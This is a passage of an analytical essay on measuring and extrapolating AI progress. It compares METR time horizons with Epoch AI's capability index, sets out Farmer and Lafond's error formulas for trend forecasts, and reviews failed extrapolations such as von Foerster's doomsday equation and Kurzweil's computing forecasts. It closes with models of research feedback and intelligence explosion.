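| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 719 minutes |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 date from before the correction, and those for Anthropic's two Claude models date from after it. The correction's effect is small compared with the uncertainty at the top of the table. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

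The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Well-defined tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real jobs. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

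METR concedes much of this. The people it times are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. It has also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in actual research than the chart suggests.

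These criticisms are strong reasons not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of somebody's job, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If every horizon were shorter on real work by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart would be lower but have the same slope. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would also change the slope, but his comparison of growth rates covers only June to October 2026.

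*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update to its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

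### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one score per model. It needs no human times. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

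Two equally difficult benchmarks can differ in how much a model must improve to raise its score. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more capability points to go from a score of 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points for the same gain.

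Epoch AI collects benchmark scores and estimates the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best fit the scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how far the model's ability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score therefore has no margin of error. If Epoch AI had fixed GPT-5 at 230 instead, every gap on the chart would be five times as large without any change in the models' abilities.

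OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score from August 2025 gives the leading model a score of about 167 in November 2026.

### One improvement, several curves

GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about two and a half years apart. The table compares them on both measures and includes the benchmark scores that the ECI formula predicts for each.

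| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| ECI | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points |
| Predicted score on WeirdML | 17% | 59% | 3.4-fold |
| Predicted score on ARC-AGI | 1.6% | 72% | 45-fold |

On linear axes, the time horizon rises more and more steeply, while the ECI climbs in a nearly straight line. Their formulas are the same, except that the logarithm of the time horizon takes the place of the ECI's ability score. The curves differ because METR exponentiates this logarithm to report minutes, while Epoch AI reports the ability score itself.

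The growth rates of ECI scores and time horizons agree quite well. If 24.2 ECI points correspond to 5.9 doublings of the time horizon, one doubling equals 4.1 points. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would then double every 3.5 months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's original paper gave about seven months, but that was for the whole period since 2019.

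The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the general point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), long before either chart existed: "If we measure intelligence in logspace, exponential growth is merely linear." The point matters because forecasters now argue from the shape of the curve, though Walsh called it a quibble and went on to assume that some reasonable scale exists.

O'Neill and colleagues extend the trend in METR's data and expect AI in 2030 to be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4". That number is a ratio of task lengths, equal to 12.3 doublings. At 4.1 ECI points per doubling, the same forecast is a rise of about 50 points, a figure most readers would react to differently.

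The choice of scale can also decide whether returns are diminishing. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes 17 months to rise tenfold. In that time, the ECI rises by 20 points and the time horizon grows about 20-fold. On the first measure, each tenfold increase in compute buys the same fixed gain, as Rescher's law would have it. On the second, the results grow faster than the compute. (Better algorithms produced some of the gain, so compute doesn't deserve all the credit on either measure.)

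### Which scales have a natural unit?

A scale needs a true zero for "twice as much" to be meaningful, and equal steps for "the same gain again" to be meaningful. Training compute has both, because zero operations means no computing and every operation counts as the same amount of computing. Dollars and hours of wages also have both. Nordhaus's index has a true zero, but its unit combines arithmetic, memory and benchmark results in a mix that changes over time.

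*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the time horizon is not a solid measure of ability, even though it is given in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one 426 minutes longer. If ability rose in proportion to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing. The essay suggests that the time horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A child might need years of study to solve a problem that takes a mathematics student an hour, but few would call the student thousands of times more able.

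The number of minutes a task takes also depends on who is timed. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. Timing only such experts would lower all the horizons. If they were ten times as fast on every task, the line would keep its slope, but familiarity with a project probably saves more time on some tasks than on others.

METR's scale measures the length of a single task and leaves out how much work a system gets through. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and METR reserves longer times for work that can't easily be split. METR's hours therefore don't add up the way paid hours do, which weakens the best argument for measuring progress in minutes. That argument is that employers pay for labor by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice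 as much.

Taking the logarithm doesn't make the steps equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 3.1 lie below 30 minutes, so more than half of them were fairly easy.

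The ECI has no true zero, and its steps are equal only if every benchmark follows a logistic curve of the same basic shape. According to the essay, other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, so the broad picture would stay the same. But the data can't show that one gain of ten points was as large as another.

When machines and people are scored on the same scale, the date on which an AI system passes a person on a given test doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced. The date is the same whether the chart shows minutes, logarithms of minutes or any other measure that keeps the scores in the same order. A forecast of that date still depends on the curve used to extend the line.

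### A bend that both charts share

Both charts get steeper in 2024. The essay explains how steady progress could produce this apparent acceleration, even though the charts seem to confirm each other. METR's shortest tasks are single small steps, while its longer ones need many steps in a row. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, it completes 35% of ten-step tasks. At 95% per step, it completes 60% of them. Because small improvements per step have a larger effect on longer tasks, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved on to them.

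Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks have appeared since the start of 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. They also test what reasoning models do well. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models gradually, shows no acceleration in 2024, as would be expected if the essay's explanation is right.

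The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive, and one benchmark provides only limited support. Reasoning models may well have sped up progress. But the ECI and the time horizon could be distorted in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an acceleration than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

### When a benchmark runs out

Nordhaus could track the speed of addition for a century because a machine can always add faster, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, and the ECI formula gives a similar timescale. ARC-AGI scores stay between 10% and 90% for models with an ECI of roughly 135 to 156. The leading models gain 14 ECI points a year, so they cross that range in 18 months. The range for WeirdML is much wider and takes nearly four years to cross.

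By the same formula, a model at 167 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI. A model at 177 would score almost the same, so the benchmark can no longer measure the difference between them.

Harder tests don't necessarily stay useful for longer. When FrontierMath's fourth tier of research-level mathematics problems came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in a corrected set, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

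Any long series on AI ability therefore has to join shorter ones, as Nordhaus's hardware series does. He could check his joins by running a trillion additions on a modern machine. AI researchers can run old models on new tasks, but the results may not match those from the old tasks. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes on its original tasks and at 214 minutes, 56% longer, after it enlarged the set.

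## How far a fitted trend can be extended

Extending a fitted line into the future assumes that later years will follow the same trend. Researchers have tested this assumption on technologies with long price records. They made forecasts from the early part of each record and compared them with the later part to see how quickly the forecasts become inaccurate.

### Technology costs as a random walk

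In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. Most forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and extend it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead and treat the series as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with a typical size of K.

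The two methods differ after an unusual year. Suppose a price has been falling by 10% a year and has reached 90. The trend implies 81 for the next year, but the price stays at 90. A forecaster who extends the old line still expects about 73 the year after. A forecaster who uses the random walk expects 81, because in that model the price isn't expected to return to the old line. Shocks add up in this model, so a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

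In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, as the average yearly change over the last m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the mean squared error in the logarithm of cost is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which affects every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from the estimate of the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the error in estimating K.

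The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) in multiples of K.

| Years ahead | 5-year record | 20-year record | Unlimited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals, beer and milk. They picked a past year, used only the six previous years of prices, and forecast prices up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

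The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, apparently because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to precede another such year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for this tendency, and with θ at 0.63 the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every distance. They chose that value to fit the same errors, which partly explains the match, but a single value could easily have failed to fit the errors at 20 different distances.

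Longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest tested in detail. Trends sometimes changed suddenly, but not often or sharply enough to make old data useless. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

The test is biased toward the method in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the results apply to trends that did continue in the same general direction.

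### A forecast for solar panels

Their worked example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The record supplied 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The most likely path for 2030, 17 years ahead, leads to

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

With θ included, the variance of the forecast is K² × A/(1 + θ²), where

A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

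With these numbers, A is 66.2 and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price is 1.03, a factor of 2.8 in price. There is about a two-thirds chance that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 95% chance that it will be between 2 cents and $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimate a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The band is wide even though the trend had lasted for decades. One standard deviation equals ten years of progress at the average rate.

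Steeper trends tend to have larger shocks. Transistor prices had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of a factor of 5 after 17 years. But transistors improved so fast that a factor of 5 is only about three years of progress. Transistor prices are therefore harder to predict than solar panel prices, but the date when transistors will reach a given price is easier to predict.

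Farmer and Lafond also calculated the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another. Suppose a rival to solar panels costs a third as much as they do in 2013, and its price has no trend but varies as much as theirs. The two trend lines cross after ln 3 / 0.10, or 11 years, in 2024, when the chance that solar is cheaper is 50%. By 2030, six years later, it has risen to only 66%. Similarly, on the date when machine and human trend lines are supposed to meet, the chance that machines are ahead is 50% at best.

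### Which simple rule forecasts best

Progress may depend on something other than time, such as how much is produced. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules on 62 technologies, again by using earlier data to forecast later results that were already known. Under Moore's law, cost falls over time. Under Wright's law, which began as an observation about aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Goddard's rule uses only the current year's production, and the other three rules are variations or combinations of these.

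Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule was worse over short distances. A formula from Nordhaus that combines Wright's law with Moore's gave the worst forecasts. It fitted the past well but made large and erratic errors when extended, because its extra parameter had fitted noise. A near-perfect R² on past data, which some curves in this field have, is therefore weak support for a forecast.

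Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−at) and total production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to total production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. If a is 0.10 and g is 0.30, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 21%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for either law.

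Trends fitted to date and trends fitted to production give different forecasts if production stops growing at its usual rate, but the data contain few clear cases of that. Training compute may become such a case, because most of its growth comes from rising budgets. If costs grow at Epoch AI's rate of 3.5-fold a year, a $100 million training run would be followed five years later by one costing more than $50 billion. Anyone who extends the trend by date alone assumes that companies will keep funding this growth.

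### METR's trend from 2019, 2023 or 2024

A forecaster also has to decide how much of the past to use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, gives doubling times for three periods. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Getting from there to a month of work, or 167 hours, takes

log₂(167 × 60 / 320) = 4.97 doublings.

The last column counts from the model's release in November 2025.

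| Data used | Doubling time | Time to reach a work-month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.7 years | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

The first and last forecasts differ by 1.5 years, and the gap grows as the forecasts extend further. For a work-year of 2,000 hours, the same rates give 4.6 years and 2.1 years, a gap of 2.5 years.

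The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. Growth across that range would take about six months at the fastest rate and more than a year at the slowest.

Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longest record, because a few unusual years can easily distort a short one. When METR first suggested in 2025 that progress had sped up, its faster estimate was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. But Farmer and Lafond's evidence comes from prices, and a long record is misleading if the trend really has changed. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a plausible cause of such a change.

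METR's own revision shows how easily doubling times fitted to short periods can change. In January it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, though METR had to keep its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. One version of GPT-4 lost 57% of its time horizon while GPT-5's rose by more than half, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times, and the other 26 have only estimates.

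### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a corrected horizon of 293 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 from that value predicts about 380 minutes for the new model, and extending the trend since 2024 predicts about 520. METR's estimate of 719 minutes favors the faster trend, but its wide interval includes both predictions.

Adding the new results changed the long-period estimates only a little. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov) listed updated METR doubling times of 183 days for the whole record and 123 days since 2023. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses results up to April, gives about 188 and 129 days for the same periods.

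Fits to shorter periods gave shorter doubling times. akimakimov fitted the leading models himself and got 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. A doubling time of 45.5 days means growth of about 260-fold a year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, growth at that rate would have reached the work-month in July 2026. Six months of data, with errors this large on each model, can't support such a forecast.

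Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, is another reason the recent pace might not last. Developers have been giving it a growing share of training compute, and that share could rise quickly while it was small. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the total.

By spring 2026 the leading models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, and a work-month is ten times that long. METR's results from the first half of the year therefore can't show whether the slow or the fast forecast is closer to the truth.

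### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

The best-documented failure of an extended trend concerns world population. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The formula reaches infinity when t is 2026.87, which the paper presented as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday.

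In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues justified the shape of their curve by arguing that people cooperate and invent, so a larger population can overcome more of the limits on its growth. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) put the date in its title but reported that von Foerster did not expect a literal doomsday and was using the equation to get attention.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
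|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | −8% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | −12% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | +13% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | +240% |

For three decades the formula seemed too cautious. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, close to halfway between 1960 and 2026. Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) reports that, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, population began to fall short in about 1993. The figures are so close together that a difference of a year or two means little.

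The break from the trend was visible much earlier in the growth rate. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined. The formula requires a rate that keeps rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.3% in about 1984 and 3.7% in 2000. Because actual growth in 1963 was well above the required rate, population rose above the curve and stayed there long after growth had begun to slow. Between 1975 and 2000, growth averaged 1.6% a year, while the formula required 2.6%.

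Total population seemed to follow the forecast until the 1990s, but the trouble was visible in the growth rate about twenty years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

The 1960 paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. This margin reflects how precisely the data determine the formula's constants. It doesn't include the chance that people will stop behaving as the formula assumes, which happened when birth rates fell. The margins on Korotayev's and METR's fitted trends have the same limitation.

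A forecaster can also keep the formula but move the date. *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version in which changing the exponent makes a doomsday around 2100 fit reasonably well. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a singular date of 2030. That fit describes the period of acceleration, but the 2024 population of about 8.2 billion is far below what such a curve gives for its last years.

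IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) quotes the demographer Peter McDonald as saying that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

### Kurzweil's forecast of computing per dollar

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares his forecast with the data in his 2024 sequel, which lists the record-holding machines up to a Google chip from 2023. He had expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 operations a second by 2023, which was his estimate for a human brain. The actual figure was about 10^14, two orders of magnitude lower.

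Chance alone is unlikely to explain this miss, if transistor prices are a fair guide. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with their figures for transistors, gives a standard deviation of a factor of 5.4 for a forecast 18 years ahead, so a hundredfold miss is 2.7 standard deviations. Whole computers may vary more than transistors do, but the more likely cause is Kurzweil's assumption that growth would accelerate. His forecast for the mid-2040s is 10^26 operations a second. Reaching that from 10^16 in 2023 would require computing per dollar to double every eight months, faster than the yearly doubling he had reported in 2001.

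If computing per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, it would reach 10^16 in about 2035, twelve years later than forecast, and 10^26 only in the 2090s. *Halfway to the Singularity* predicts slower progress, with 10^15 to 10^16 the most likely level for 2045. That would mean growth of only 11% to 23% a year, well below recent rates, and the essay gives no calculation for it. Kurzweil's sequel still relies on exponential growth in computing per dollar but gives no numerical forecasts of it.

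The essay also describes an apparent confirmation of the 2005 forecast. In one set of Hilbert and López's data, the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Extending this acceleration to the mid-2040s gives roughly Kurzweil's total. But the essay rightly questions this extrapolation, which extends three growth rates from a 21-year record across another 38 years.

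Kurzweil's other predictions have a similar record. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked 172 claims he made in 1999 about the following ten years and rated 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 claims about 2019, they rated 24% true and 67% false. Many of the claims that failed in the first review had come true by the second. He was often right about the direction but too early with the date, and his accuracy fell the further ahead he predicted.

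### Experts against the trend

Experts who know why a trend exists often predict no better than someone who simply extends the line. Wyman reports that in the 1940s Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis, leading demographers at Princeton, projected the world population for 2000. Population grew three and a half times as fast as they projected. The doomsday formula, made 15 years later by people outside demography, overestimated the population in 2000 by only 13%.

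In 1947 the US Census Bureau published a range of forecasts for the country's population, and within three years the actual population had passed the highest of them. The Bureau had discounted a recent rise in growth. It then raised its forecasts on the assumption that the rise would continue, but growth slowed.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, revisits forecasts for 2026 that the researcher had made only a month before. The researcher works on the measurements and had just studied them, but already thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too low. When the forecasts were made, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had covered well over half the distance from five hours to 20, measured in doublings.

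This is one person's experience over one month, which began just before an unusually large jump. Experts also err in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They recommend using expert opinion and trends side by side, because a forecaster can at least check how accurate an extended trend has been in the past.

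### From a measured quantity to an event

Farmer and Lafond could compare thousands of forecasts like theirs with what happened because solar panels have a recorded price for every year. There is no comparable record for human-level AI. Forecasting it from a trend requires predicting a quantity, choosing the value at which human-level AI should arrive, and showing that reaching that value is enough for it to arrive. The error formulas apply only to the prediction of the quantity.

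When the fitted line is steep, the choice of threshold for human-level performance can change the forecast date less than people expect. Suppose one forecaster thinks a system is at a human level if it completes month-long tasks half the time, and another requires the same success rate on ten-year tasks. The second threshold is 120 times the first, or 6.9 more doublings. That adds 3.7 years at METR's slowest rate and 1.7 years at its fastest.

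But both forecasters assume that a system with a long enough time horizon will also have a human worker's other abilities, such as choosing worthwhile questions. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the horizon will reach a work-month by 2028, and a 50% chance that such a system could do a researcher's job, should give only a 40% chance that both are true. Past data can partly support the 80% estimate, but the 50% has to come from an argument about what the tasks measure.

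A forecast can also be wrong about hardware and still be right about the event it was used to predict. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, and his forecast of the computing power that $1,000 would buy in 2023 was a hundred times too high. AI systems still improved rapidly during those years, partly because companies spent far more on training than he had assumed. His hardware error is therefore weak evidence against the 2029 date, just as Moravec's more accurate hardware forecast is weak evidence for human-like machines.

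Chess was easier to forecast because a program rated above the world champion should, by the definition of the rating, win a match against the champion. Forecasters could extend the trend in program ratings to estimate when that would happen. They have no such rating for scientific or engineering work.

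## Whether faster machines make knowledge grow faster

Machine progress speeds up the growth of knowledge only if more machine effort produces more research results. A thousand times the effort could bring a thousand times as many discoveries a year, or hardly more than before. The outcome depends on how much harder research gets as knowledge advances, and on how much of the work machines can speed up.

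### Speed as a function of the level reached

In its general form, Ord's equation for the speed of progress is

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is the level already reached, in knowledge or in AI ability, and f(A) is the speed of progress at that level. The powers of A behind the basic growth curves are one family of such functions. An appendix to his paper lists many others, including most of these.

| f(A), leaving out constants | A after time t | Kind of growth |
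|---|---|---|
| 1/A | √t | Slower than linear |
| Constant | t | Linear |
| √A | t² | Between linear and exponential |
| A | e^t | Exponential |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | Faster than exponential, but always finite |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Hyperbolic, infinite at date t* |

Each small step dA takes time dA/f(A), and the time to get from one level to another is the sum of the times for the steps between them. Suppose two fields start at level 1 and grow by 10% a year at first. In one, f(A) is 0.1√A, so progress speeds up more slowly than the level rises. In the other, f(A) is 0.1A². The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth for comparison.

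| Level reached | f(A) = 0.1√A | f(A) = 0.1A | f(A) = 0.1A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 180 years | 46 years | 9.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1,980 years | 92 years | 9.999 years |

The first doubling takes between five and eight years in all three columns, but the columns differ greatly after that. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about f, because the outcome depends on levels nobody has reached yet.

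### Fewer easy ideas, more researchers

Economists often write f as a product of two effects:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises, as Bloom and Jones found across the US economy. The exponent on A is 1 − β, so if β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

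The exponent changes if AI systems do the research. If A measures the efficiency of AI software, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed amount of computing power can run. L is then proportional to A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. With λ at 1 and β at ½, the exponent rises from ½ to 1½, and growth changes from slower than exponential to hyperbolic, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β.

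### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrates the two outcomes with two versions of an example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same computers can then run two AI systems, and four after the next doubling. Research gets harder in both versions, but at different rates.

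| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed, slowing case | Months | Papers needed, speeding-up case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows down if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last, and speeds up if it takes less than twice as many. In the case where progress speeds up, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

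Eth and Davidson summarize this with the returns to software research, R, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/R − 1) times as long as the last.

| R | Length of each doubling compared with the last | If the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 3 doublings in the first year |
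| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings in the first year |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Infinite after 3.4 months |

Epoch AI's central estimates of R are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise these figures because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, either of which might double R. Their best guess is 1 to 4, though the adjustments are judgements rather than measurements.

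They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger and more numerous experiments. Better software does reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if researchers have already found most of the good algorithms for small computers, research with fixed hardware would get harder much faster than the historical record suggests.

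The range from 0.5 to 2 covers every row of the table, from three doublings in a year to an infinite number in less than four months. The estimates make acceleration plausible but can't show that it would happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that this feedback would accelerate progress.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main forecast is a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. They argue that fast growth in AI research effort after parity would be enough to achieve this, even without this runaway feedback. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade.

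A simplified version of their model, with λ equal to 1, gives the same figure. Here technology depends on the total research effort to date. If effort has long grown by 4% a year, the total has too, and a century of ordinary progress raises it by a factor of 1.04^100, or about 50. The total so far equals 26 years of effort at today's level, so a 50-fold rise takes nearly 1,300 more years of today's effort. To fit that into a decade, effort has to grow by about 90% a year, which makes it 600 times as large by the end.

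In the conservative case, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after reaching parity with human effort, and AI does not speed up its own software progress. Total effort then rises about ten million-fold in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. The figure falls to about 220 years if duplicated work means that doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 41% (λ = ½). Under that assumption, making a century of progress in a decade takes about 25,000-fold growth in effort.

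The forecast can therefore hold even if returns diminish quite steeply. It depends much more on the assumption that AI effort can replace everything else that goes into research, including experiments, equipment and waiting time.

### How a slow step caps the gain

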